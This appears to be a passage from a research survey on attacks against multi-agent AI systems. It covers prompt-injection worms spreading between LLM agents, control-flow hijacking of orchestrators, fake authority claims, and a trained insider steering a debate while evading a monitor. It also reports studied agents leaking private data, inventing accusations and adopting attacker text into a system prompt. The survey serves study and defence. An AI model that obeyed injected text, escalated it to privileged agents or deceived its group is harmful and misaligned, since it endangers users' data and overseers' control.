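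Attackers can also exploit the way teammates help a unit under attack. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker disrupts one randomly chosen unit and then, for the next three steps, the units most likely to help it. The attacker uses a planning model to search up to 20 steps ahead for the moment when this would do the most harm. Across six StarCraft scenarios, the team's average win rate fell from 98.7% to 39.4%, compared with 78.6% under random disruption. Win rates under the Wolfpack attack ranged from 10.4% to 84.4%, depending on the scenario. This attacker can replace the units' actions directly, which gives it much more power than an attacker who can only change a few pixels.

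In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) gave the attacker access to incoming messages for one agent at a time. They describe the timing of attacks on teams as unexplored, although the Wolfpack attack had already addressed it. Their method calculates how sensitive each agent's decision is to each message, then uses this to choose which agent to attack, when, and through which messages. In one test, up to 20 cars shared their observations to avoid collisions at four junctions. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions on average.

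| How the attacker picked moments and victims | Collisions, 25% of steps attacked | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to messages | 13.55 | 17.29 | 15.29 |
| Gap between best and worst action (Lin and colleagues' rule) | 8.08 | 15.23 | 22.00 |
| Ratio of best to worst action | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The attack in the last row changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no collisions, presumably because it was used when the action hardly mattered. Its success rate would be 100% if measured by changed actions. Lin and colleagues' rule was designed for single agents but still worked well, and it did the most damage at the highest attack rate.

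Other teams were much harder to harm. When the cars used a small vocabulary of signals they had learned themselves, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions on average. In a navigation game, disturbing a quarter of the steps even raised the team's reward, from 1.56 to about 2 under several of the methods, so the team can't have been playing very well before the attack.

Most of this work measures lost reward, which needn't mean that anything unsafe happened. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) instead attacks teams trained to respect safety limits, and measures a safety cost that rises when agents break those limits. The attacker disturbs the observations of a few randomly chosen agents, and assumes in its planning that the others will compensate as well as they can. The table shows results for six agents trained with a method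 called MACPO to perform a simulated robot-hand task together.

| Agents disturbed | Safety cost, planned attack | Reward | Safety cost, random noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 526.3 | 66.1 | 526.3 |
| 1 | 106.5 | 530.2 | 95.8 | 515.7 |
| 2 | 126.4 | 544.8 | 107.2 | 504.6 |
| 3 | 129.8 | 537.6 | 128.8 | 497.4 |

With three victims, random noise was about as dangerous as the planned attack, but only the noise lowered the reward. An operator who monitored only the team's performance would therefore have missed the planned attack. Planning made more difference against a team trained with another method, MAPPO-Lag, where noise caused no violations but the planned attack on three agents raised the cost from 0 to 21.4.

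Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost from a single step of attack. The limit grows with the square of the number of victims, so it is nine times as high for three victims as for one. In the table, three victims added only about 1.6 times as much safety cost as one. The attacker in these tests knew the agents' policies and the state of the whole environment, so a typical intruder would probably do worse. An attacker who chose the victims carefully might do better, though.

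These attacks make a team perform worse or break more limits, but none tries to bring it into a joint state that the attacker specified in advance. The evidence that attackers can choose when to attack a team is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can choose the state it ends up in.

### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against attacks until it learns to resist them. Gleave and colleagues tried this with their runner, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner up instead of confusing it.

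KataGo's developer also responded to the ring attack, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on it. The networks that Wang and colleagues beat in 2022 have therefore given way to better-defended ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested these and two other defences:

- **Practice positions:** The defended program never lost to the original adversary. After further training, which took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. Against a newer network from May 2024, another adversary won 56%, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
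- **Repeated rounds:** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but a new one won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, after less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. Ring attacks beat that too.

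Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program seemed unable to apply a defense against one to the others. Adversarial training makes attacks harder, especially when the program searches deeply, but in these tests the attacker needed much less computing power than the defender.

The results for teams look better so far. Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained a StarCraft team against their own attack. The team won 93.4% of its battles under that attack, compared with 39.4% for the undefended team, and over 93% against two other kinds of attack. However, the Go programs also did well against known attacks, and lost once someone trained a new attacker to beat them.

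## How does a hostile instruction spread between language-model agents and gain authority?

Language-model agents write to one another in the same ordinary language as their instructions, so an attacker can reach them more directly than learning agents. Attacks on learning agents disturb what an agent observes and usually reach its teammates only indirectly. Hostile text can spread between language-model agents when one agent's output carries it into another's input, or into a memory that several agents read. It can also gain authority when trusted agents pass it along to one with the privileges to act on it.

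A hostile instruction can spread between agents without gaining authority, and the reverse is also possible. A message that every agent copies to the next may do little harm if none of them can do anything important. A fake invoice can do harm by reaching just one agent that is able to pay it.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models the spread of hostile content between agents as an infectious disease. In each round, agents chat in random pairs, with one asking and the other answering, and only the asker can infect its partner. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents carrying the hostile content in round $t$. A carrier that questions a clean partner infects it with probability $\beta$. A carrier loses the content with probability $\gamma$ per round, for example because newer material pushes it out of memory.

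An answering agent becomes a new carrier if it was clean, its partner is a carrier and the infection succeeds, which has probability $\beta c_t(1-c_t)$. Since half the agents answer,

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta c_t(1-c_t)-\gamma c_t.$$

While carriers are rare, $1-c_t$ is close to 1, so each round multiplies their number by about $1+\beta/2-\gamma$, and the number grows only if $\beta>2\gamma$. This is the same as requiring each early carrier to infect more than one other agent on average, because a carrier keeps the content for an average of $1/\gamma$ rounds and asks in half of them, infecting about $\beta/(2\gamma)$ others. Growth slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and it stops when their share reaches $1-2\gamma/\beta$.

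Suppose $\beta=0.8$ and one agent in a thousand starts as a carrier.

| Chance of losing the content each round ($\gamma$) | Others infected per carrier, early on | Early change per round | Long-run share of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | +30% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | +10% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −10% | 0% |

With $\gamma=0.1$, a tenth of the agents are carriers after 18 rounds and half after 27. If a defender cleared memories often enough to raise $\gamma$ to 0.4, the spread would end however many carriers there were at the start, even though agents could still be infected.

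The equation describes averages in a large group whose members meet at random. An infection that starts from one agent can die out by chance. Many real groups also have fixed connections, so a carrier may keep reaching the same two neighbours.

### Agent Smith and Prompt Infection

Gu and colleagues tested this on agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that takes images as well as text. Each agent kept an album of up to ten images. When an agent asked its partner a question, it picked an image from its album to send along, and the partner saved a copy. The attackers slightly altered an ordinary picture so that agents would tend to pick it and then produce a harmful sentence the attackers had chosen.

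In groups of 256, giving the picture to one agent was enough to get about 98% of the agents producing the sentence by round 24. With albums of two images, agents lost the picture sooner, and the share at round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. The picture still reached 90% of the agents by about round 24, so the smaller album slowed the spread without taking it below the threshold. Hostile text infected no agents, perhaps because these small models were poor at following it.

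In the best-known result, a simulation of a million agents, nearly all had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. A caption in the paper describes the simulation as starting from one agent, but the researchers gave the picture to 1,024 agents to save computation. The spread is exponential either way, but starting from one agent would have taken longer. Only agents asking questions can infect others, so the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average. At that rate, one carrier becomes about 290,000 after 31 rounds.

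Later that year, in *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got hostile text to spread between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. They placed the text in an email, PDF or web page. The first agent in a chain read the document, and later agents refined the answer. The text told each agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and pass the text on. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that this text made groups of agents running on GPT-4o take harmful actions over 80% of the time.

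Lee and Tiwari compared this with an attack that did not copy itself. When every agent could see the whole conversation, copying raised the success rate of simple attacks on GPT-4o agents by only 14%, since later agents could already read the original text. For stealing data, which required several agents to cooperate, copying made longer chains slightly less reliable because each agent had one more task to do correctly. Copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the history, because the attack that did not copy itself then rarely got past two agents. Even a self-copying attack fails in such a chain if one agent drops the text. For example, if each of five agents passed it on 90% of the time, it would get through the whole chain 59% of the time.

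GPT-4o, the stronger model, was easier to infect overall than GPT-3.5, and it did more damage once infected because it followed the attacker's instructions more accurately. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed by accident, because the model garbled the text or did nothing useful with it.

In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs. The hostile instruction started with one agent and reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. If the number of agents carrying it had doubled every turn, it would have taken 4 and 6 turns, respectively.

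The hostile text's spread depended on the agents' memory system. Before each conversation, the software retrieved three memories, chosen partly by importance scores from a language model. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average score of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the attackers added a line that inflated the score to 10, the text spread to the whole town. This version of the attack would presumably have failed if stored text couldn't influence its own score.

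### Spread on newer systems

More recent attacks are designed to make the hostile text last. *AgentWorm* (2026) notes that Morris II, an earlier worm that spread between email assistants, stopped once the assistants no longer retrieved the infected email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) instead puts the text in files that agents save and later read back, and reports that it spread between different agent frameworks without any human action. Such a file lowers $\gamma$ in the equation because clearing the conversation doesn't remove it. The attack's success also depends on where the software places the file's contents in the model's input.

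Some newer systems block hostile instructions. *AgentWorm* found large differences between models, and some models effectively filtered out dormant hostile instructions before acting on them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 routes for injecting instructions into a six-agent system. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture cut that to 4.2%.

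The most realistic test is in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). The company ran an internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and had built up weeks of conversations. They could post in a forum, message one another, trade goods and send money. The software activated each agent every few minutes, so they acted without waiting for a request.

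The researchers sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told it to pass the request on. The message reached all six agents, and each one disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls, until the agents hit their action limits. The attack resembles CORBA, which blocked groups of agents with a message they kept repeating, but here the agents also leaked data.

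Resistance spread through the same network. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. In the model, such resistance would lower $\beta$. The post reporting these individual cases gives no success rates, so we can't tell how common either outcome was.

### Borrowing another agent's privileges

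An attacker who wants to run a program on someone's computer doesn't need to infect every agent, only to get the request to one that can run programs. Triedman and colleagues call their method control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and decides who does what. The attack uses the trust between the agents:

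1. The user trusts the system to open a web page or file.
2. The agent that opens it passes on what it found, including hostile text that poses as a report on how the task is going.
3. The orchestrator trusts reports from its own agents and changes the plan.
4. The agent that runs code trusts the orchestrator and runs the attacker's program.

The orchestrator needs progress reports to recover from ordinary errors, so it can't ignore them. But it has no reliable way to distinguish a report that an agent wrote from one that an agent copied from a web page. By the last step, the attacker's request looks like an instruction from the orchestrator.

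Triedman and colleagues tested this on AutoGen and two similar frameworks, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The table gives the share of 60 attempts in which a malicious web page got the system to run the program. CrewAI didn't work with the Gemini models.

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
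| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents take fixed turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's summary gives averages of 45% to 64% for these setups, but the model results in the table average 49% to 77%. All four models are old.

When a user directly asked for the same kind of program, GPT-4o never ran it and refused 72% of the time. Earlier forms of prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. So the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests gave little protection once they arrived through other agents. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own malicious program with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings about the danger in the code but reported success to the orchestrator,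 which told it to go ahead.

The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered and how many steps it required. Against MetaGPT running on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 90% of the time through a malicious web page but only 8% of the time through a malicious local file. With GPT-4o in every role, CrewAI ran the web attacker's program 62% of the time but completed a multi-step theft of personal data only 27% of the time.

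Attackers can also falsely claim authority. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested 300 adversarial cases on ten models, in teams of four agents working on tasks such as finance and healthcare. In one type of attack, the user's request included a false statement that it came from someone in charge. This attack succeeded in 78% to 82% of cases on average, depending on how AutoGen coordinated the agents. However, the attacker must be able to alter the user's request, which the owner of a web page cannot do.

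Checking a message with others may not help if the attacker controls them too. On the Microsoft network, an attacker set up three fake accounts with official-sounding names. Each told the same agents about an invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many of the agents checked, got their confirmation and disclosed private information. One added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before everything else, which gave a stranger's message the status of a developer's instruction. Others refused, including one that replied that several accounts agreeing with each other did not prove their authority.

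### How roles, connections and memory change the result

The layout of a group of agents affects how a hostile instruction spreads and gains authority, but no layout is best against every attack. Kavathekar and colleagues also hid instructions in material that the agents' tools returned. The table shows how often the agents carried out these instructions, with 50 cases per model in each row.

| How AutoGen coordinated the agents | Average of ten models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
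|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator (Magentic-One) | 27% | 8% | 16% |
| Agents take fixed turns | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| Each agent picks the next | 52% | 38% | 68% |

The central orchestrator was clearly the safest here, yet control-flow hijacking often succeeded against the same Magentic-One orchestrator. A plausible explanation is that stray instructions have less chance to change what happens next when the orchestrator has a plan, but hijacking gets the orchestrator itself to change the plan.

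In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied agents' roles, connections and memory separately across 13 designs. The attacker is a user who openly asks for something harmful, so the results show whether the group detects a harmful goal, not whether hostile text gets in from outside. The table shows how often groups with four specialists, running on GPT-4o, completed the harmful task. In the star, an orchestrator directed the specialists. In the chain, each specialist passed its work to the next, and in the mesh they talked freely.

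| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the star topology, the orchestrator split the job into small steps, such as opening a page or clicking a button, that looked harmless to the specialist agents. In the mesh, every agent could see the whole goal and refuse it. The chain did worst on coding, probably because a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

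Dividing the work among specialists mattered more for security than having several agents. On browser tasks, an orchestrator with one general-purpose assistant completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than a single agent. An orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The specialists were also slightly better than the single agent at harmless tasks, so a developer who tested only performance would have chosen the less secure design.

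Shared memory can help agents either notice a harmful plan or carry it out, and adding it had no consistent effect. On coding tasks, it raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. On desktop tasks, the rate in the mesh rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, a difference of only two tasks out of 44.

These differences were much smaller with better models. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful requests in any design and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%, while Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 9% to 40% when the work was split between two specialists. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful requests. This is good evidence that strong safety training can still work when agents divide up a harmful request from the user. It is weaker evidence about hijacking, where the user's request is innocent and the hostile instruction looks like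 routine information from another agent.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, studied the effect of network shape by introducing misinformation, bias and harmful content into networks with different connections. The networks tended to settle into a steady state only after several rounds of messages, so an early measurement can be misleading. Similarly, in the epidemic model, two groups may start with the same share of carriers and end up with very different shares.

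### Choosing the victim and the moment

In several of these attacks, the attacker chose exactly what harm would occur. Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its output matched the chosen sentence word for word, and in Triedman and colleagues' attacks, the attacker supplied the program that the victim's computer ran. These attackers had much more control than those who attacked learning teams, because a language model can follow detailed instructions from someone who knows little about how it works.

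The attacker's control over who was targeted varied more. In Microsoft Research's worm test, the agents picked each new target themselves, so the attacker did not control the route. In another test, which had a definite target, the attacker told one agent to befriend another and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire and, within five messages, obtained the other user's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The attacker never contacted the victim or the victim's agent.

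An attacker could also turn the group against a chosen agent. In one case, the attacker got an agent to post a false accusation about another and nudged a few more to support it. The thread then drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented further evidence. The attacker chose the general accusation, and the agents supplied most of the details.

Attacks seem harder to carry out when they need several compromised agents to act together. In the *TAMAS* tests, two agents with orders to collude succeeded in 0% to 34% of cases in AutoGen, depending on the model and setup. Often only one agent did its part.

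The evidence that attackers can control timing is weaker. An attacker with a malicious web page has to wait until somebody's agents visit it. In one of Triedman and colleagues' runs, a system finished reading a harmless file, explored the folder by itself, and found and ran a malicious file at a time nobody had chosen. But on a platform like Microsoft's, where agents wake every few minutes and accept messages from strangers, an attacker can choose fairly precisely when an attack starts.

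An attacker would find it harder to choose when an infection will reach a particular agent or a given share of the group. In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.1$, carriers made up a tenth of the group after 18 rounds. If $\beta$ were 0.6 instead of 0.8, that would take about 26 rounds. An attacker would need good estimates of both rates to predict this timing, and none of these studies had attackers try to do so.

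Some effects outlasted the attacker's last action. The message kept circulating for over twelve minutes without further help from the attacker, and hostile text in a saved file or a system prompt could remain until somebody finds it. It is unclear how long that text would keep working, because Microsoft Research doesn't report what the agent with the altered system prompt did afterwards.

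## How many hostile agents does it take to change a group's decision?

An attacker who controls a few ordinary members of a group can change its decision without getting the other agents to obey a hostile instruction. The controlled members keep proposing the same answer, or argue for it, until the others adopt it. Their messages need not contain any commands, so a filter for injected instructions may find nothing to block. The number of members the attacker needs varies widely with the model the other agents run on and with which agents talk to which.

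### The naming game

Researchers often study such attacks with the naming game, a simple model of how a group comes to share a convention. Two randomly chosen agents meet, and each proposes a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, but there is no reward for agreement across the whole group. Each agent remembers its last few meetings and uses them to choose its next word.

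In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 language-model agents play the game. A match earned 100 points, a mismatch cost 50, and each agent saw a record of its last five meetings. With ten words to choose from, groups running on three of the four models agreed on one word by about the fifteenth round. In a version with two words, Llama 3.1 agents kept their word after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. Once a word is slightly more common than the others, the agents who use it match more often and keep it, while the rest switch to it.

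The groups also favoured one word over the other. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose the two words about equally often, but all 40 groups settled on the same one. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the favoured word the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

### Critical mass

A committed minority is a set of agents that always use the same word, whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that makes the rest of the group change its established choice. To measure it, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful meetings in which one word was used, then introduced agents committed to the other word.

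| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the figure was 25%. Two of the results in the table are not really attacks by a minority. Sixteen of 24 agents is a majority, and the Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak word without any committed agents, so an attacker pushing them that way would have changed nothing. The counts are also rough. The researchers ran ten trials of each setup, or three for Llama 3. For the other models, they counted only changes within 30 rounds, so an attacker with more time might need fewer agents.

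A simplified rule helps explain why a few more attackers can make such a difference. Suppose an agent switches when at least three of its last five partners used the new word. If nobody else has switched yet, this happens by chance about 0.9% of the time when 10% of the group is committed, and about 10% of the time when 25% is. Increasing the attackers' share two and a half times makes a switch about twelve times as likely, and every agent that switches then helps convert others.

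These thresholds apply to attackers that only repeat themselves, whereas the Byzantine bound of one third covers attackers that can do anything.

### Why position matters

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other, which researchers call a well-mixed population. Most real systems restrict which agents can interact. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on networks of 10,000 agents.

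Querying a language model for every meeting in a group that size would cost too much, so they used policies that Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had extracted for *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings can have only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues made a table of how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory. A simulated agent looks up its memory in this table and picks a word with the listed probability. The simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

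Passaro and colleagues compared four networks. In one, every agent could meet every other, and in another, each agent had exactly four neighbours. The other two had uneven connections. In the more uneven of these, agents had 8.6 neighbours on average, but a few had up to 100. For each of four models and eleven pairs of words, in both directions, they looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the group's word in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the medians for the two uneven networks.

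| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Number of agents | Nearly even network | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 3% | 300 | 6% | 600 |
| Random | 16% | 1,600 | 13% | 1,300 |
| Worst connected | 35% | 3,500 | 15% | 1,500 |

On the most uneven network, an attacker who could choose the best positions needed about a sixth as many agents as one who placed them at random. The unrounded median for the best positions was 2.6%, or 260 agents.

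The reason seems to be that well-connected agents take part in more meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 neighbours each. Counting every connection once for each agent it joins, their share of all connections is

$$\frac{0.025\times 55}{8.64}\approx 16\%.$$

The worst-connected 35% have about four neighbours each, so they also have $0.35\times4/8.64\approx16\%$ of the connections. A random 16% of agents would have about the same share. In all three cases the attacker needs roughly the same share of the group's conversations, and the agents' positions determine how many agents that takes. These are medians over very different models and words, so the close match may be partly luck, but the calculation also works for the worst-connected agents on the nearly even network.

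A test on a well-mixed population can't reveal this weakness, because every position in it is equally good for an attacker. It can also overstate robustness when attackers have random positions. An attacker needed 29% of a well-mixed population to overturn the strong word among Phi-4 agents, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama 3.1 agents, the share rose from 24% to 31%. Fewer connections consistently made the group easier to tip in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, so developers would have to test the network they plan to use.

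The share of attackers needed also varies widely from word to word, which the medians don't show. Between 1 and 32 attackers out of 10,000 were enough to displace some weak words among Llama agents, while in 27 cases attackers had to make up at least 95% of the group.

It's unclear how far these numbers apply to working systems. The agents choose between two words, remember five meetings, and in each group are all copies of one model. The four models tested (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) are now old. An agent that follows a table also can't ask a neighbour why it never changes its word. Switching to a new word would be unsafe only if something important depended on it, as could happen if a company's agents had to agree on which label marks an invoice as approved.

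### One persuasive member

Agents in the naming game never give reasons, but many real groups discuss a question before deciding. In the standard method, from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own over a few rounds. The groups usually converged on one answer, and the paper describes the agents as relatively "agreeable".

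Agreeable agents don't necessarily follow a peer who is wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents who started in a correct majority were still correct after the debate more than 97% of the time. But their opponents were only mistaken, not trying to mislead them. *Persuasion from Within* tested an insider trained to persuade. The insider ran on Qwen3-4B and debated three honest agents running on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its task was to promote an assigned wrong answer on each of 400 multiple-choice exam questions.

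The insider first learned to imitate the honest agents from about 3,000 recorded debates. During a debate, it wrote several possible messages, used the imitation to predict how the others would respond, and sent the most promising one. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. An untrained insider that didn't plan ahead reduced it only to 61%, so most of the drop came from training and planning.

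In 68.5% of debates, the honest majority chose the insider's assigned answer and a language model monitoring the debate failed to identify the insider. This is unusually direct evidence that one member can steer a group to a specific wrong answer. The researchers also tested several defences, including three filters designed to counter Byzantine members.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
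|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% |
| Discard extreme answers | 68% | 46% |
| Favour confident agents | 68% | 32% |
| Discard answers the receiver rates poorly | 68% | 37% |
| Train the honest agents against the insider | 71% | 69% |

Training the honest agents almost completely stopped the attack and also protected them from a different persuader. However, the researchers didn't retrain the insider against the improved agents, and retraining was how attackers beat the defended Go programs. The insider also had advantages an outsider might lack, such as knowing the honest agents' standing instructions. In a separate game about agreeing on a number, the attack failed on Gemma-3-12B, and it also failed when the insider could talk to only one agent.

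The exam questions gave every agent the same information, but Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied groups that have to pool what they know. Five agents each saw part of a story in which people move an object around, and together they had enough information to work out where it ended up. Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, the share of runs in which most of the other four agents found the right place fell from 72.5% when everyone was honest to 14.2% when a witness to the last move lied about it.

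Part of that fall might have happened even if the witness had stayed silent instead of lying, since the group would still have lost important evidence. Votes for the liar's false location rose by 38 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, and silence is less likely to explain that rise. About half of the failed groups chose the false location, and the rest reached no agreement. The liar could therefore often prevent a correct decision, but was less able to make the group choose the false location.

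The false claim kept spreading through honest agents after the liar had left. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which honest agents remember false claims and republish them, and other agents then find what looks like evidence. When Yan and colleagues added observers who had seen none of the events, their groups were less likely to agree on a wrong location but no more likely to find the right one.

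### Misleading with true statements

An attacker may be able to mislead other agents using only true statements. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes agents that deliberately choose and order such statements so that the reader infers something false. Other agents sincerely pass on the false conclusion they have drawn.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 1,090 rumours from six news events. In one example, posts about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned a police officer near the start of the events and later reported his death. Agents concluded he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

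Asking more agents that had read the same posts gave little protection against the rumours. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the posts and all five agents' reasoning accepted 58% to 70%. Acceptance was highest with feeds of medium length, so longer feeds didn't always help the attacker.

These acceptance rates probably overstate what the attack achieved. The researchers counted rumours that no single post established, but such rumours can still be true. In a separate test on six smaller models, they compared misleading feeds with ordinary reports of the same events. Although they had picked misleading feeds that had already worked on a reference model, the strength of a model's belief in the rumour distinguished the two kinds of feed only slightly better than chance (0.55, where 0.5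 is chance and 1 is perfect). Models may therefore jump to many of these conclusions without an attacker.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. Telling agents what it found improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But the monitor found direct support in only 39% of feeds built around claims that weren't rumours, so it may also make agents doubt many sound conclusions.

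### Gradual drift of a group's aims

In all these attacks, the group gets one answer wrong. An attacker might instead try to change the group's goal gradually. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence of this. One study in their survey measures whether content becomes riskier as hostile agents interact with others, and another looks at steering a group's workflow. To show a security failure, such a study would have to state which objective should be protected and how far the group may depart from it.

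Groups can also drift without an attacker. Flint and colleagues found a pair of words where single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more settled on the other. If an attacker had been promoting the second word, observers could easily have credited the attacker with the shift.

Small changes might also be a poor guide to how close a group is to switching its decision. When Flint Ashery and colleagues used fewer committed agents than the critical mass, the population settled into using a mixture of the two words. An operator might mistake this mixture for harmless variation, even though a few more hostile members could make the whole group switch.

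### Predicting when a group will change

An attacker can often predict which option a group will choose. When GPT-4o groups chose between one pair of words, they picked their favourite in 63% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes and in all runs at the largest. Flint and colleagues found that chance events early in the game decide the outcome in small groups but average out in large ones.

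Timing follows a similar pattern. In very large populations, nearly all runs reached agreement at about the same time. In medium-sized ones, most runs finished fairly early but some took far longer, so an attacker couldn't predict when a given group would agree. These results are for groups forming a convention. Passaro and colleagues studied how attackers overturn one, but they measured the number of attackers needed, not the time.

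Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, did measure how long it takes, using simple programs instead of language models. Each ordinary agent copies the majority of what it has recently seen around it, while committed agents move about the network. The researchers fitted a formula for the average time $T$ until everyone adopts the new convention:

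$$T = 1+7.39\,f^{-1.52}\,\ln(M+5.33)\times(\text{effects of movement and connections}),$$

where $f$ is the committed share and $M$ is the number of past steps that ordinary agents remember. With the other terms fixed, doubling the committed share cuts the time to about a third ($2^{-1.52}\approx0.35$). The formula explains 91% of the variation in average times, with a typical error of 57 steps. A single attack could miss the average by much more.

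Given enough time, the committed agents in this model nearly always won. A measured critical mass may therefore partly reflect how long the experimenters waited. Committed agents that stayed put needed to make up about 25% of the population, but even slight movement reduced this share roughly tenfold.

In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, the attacker knows when the group will decide, but most of the shift toward agreement may happen early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which had no attacker, a single round of debate raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2%. An insider who wants to win over a divided panel may therefore have to act in the first round.

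Predicting when a particular agent will give in is harder. From the second round on, the imitation in *Persuasion from Within* correctly predicted the honest agents' next answers 83% of the time. This is close to the practical limit, since the agents' own model gave the same answer only 85% of the time when asked twice. But when an agent was about to change its answer, the imitation was right only 65.5% of the time.

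## Has anyone steered a real multi-agent system?

Nearly all the attacks described so far were experiments in which researchers built the group and chose the attacker's position. In the best-documented case outside the laboratory, one trader spent years moving prices in a financial market by misleading other traders and their programs. Groups of language-model agents have also been involved in serious incidents, but in the two most-cited ones, no outsider steered someone else's system.

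### Orders that nobody meant to fill

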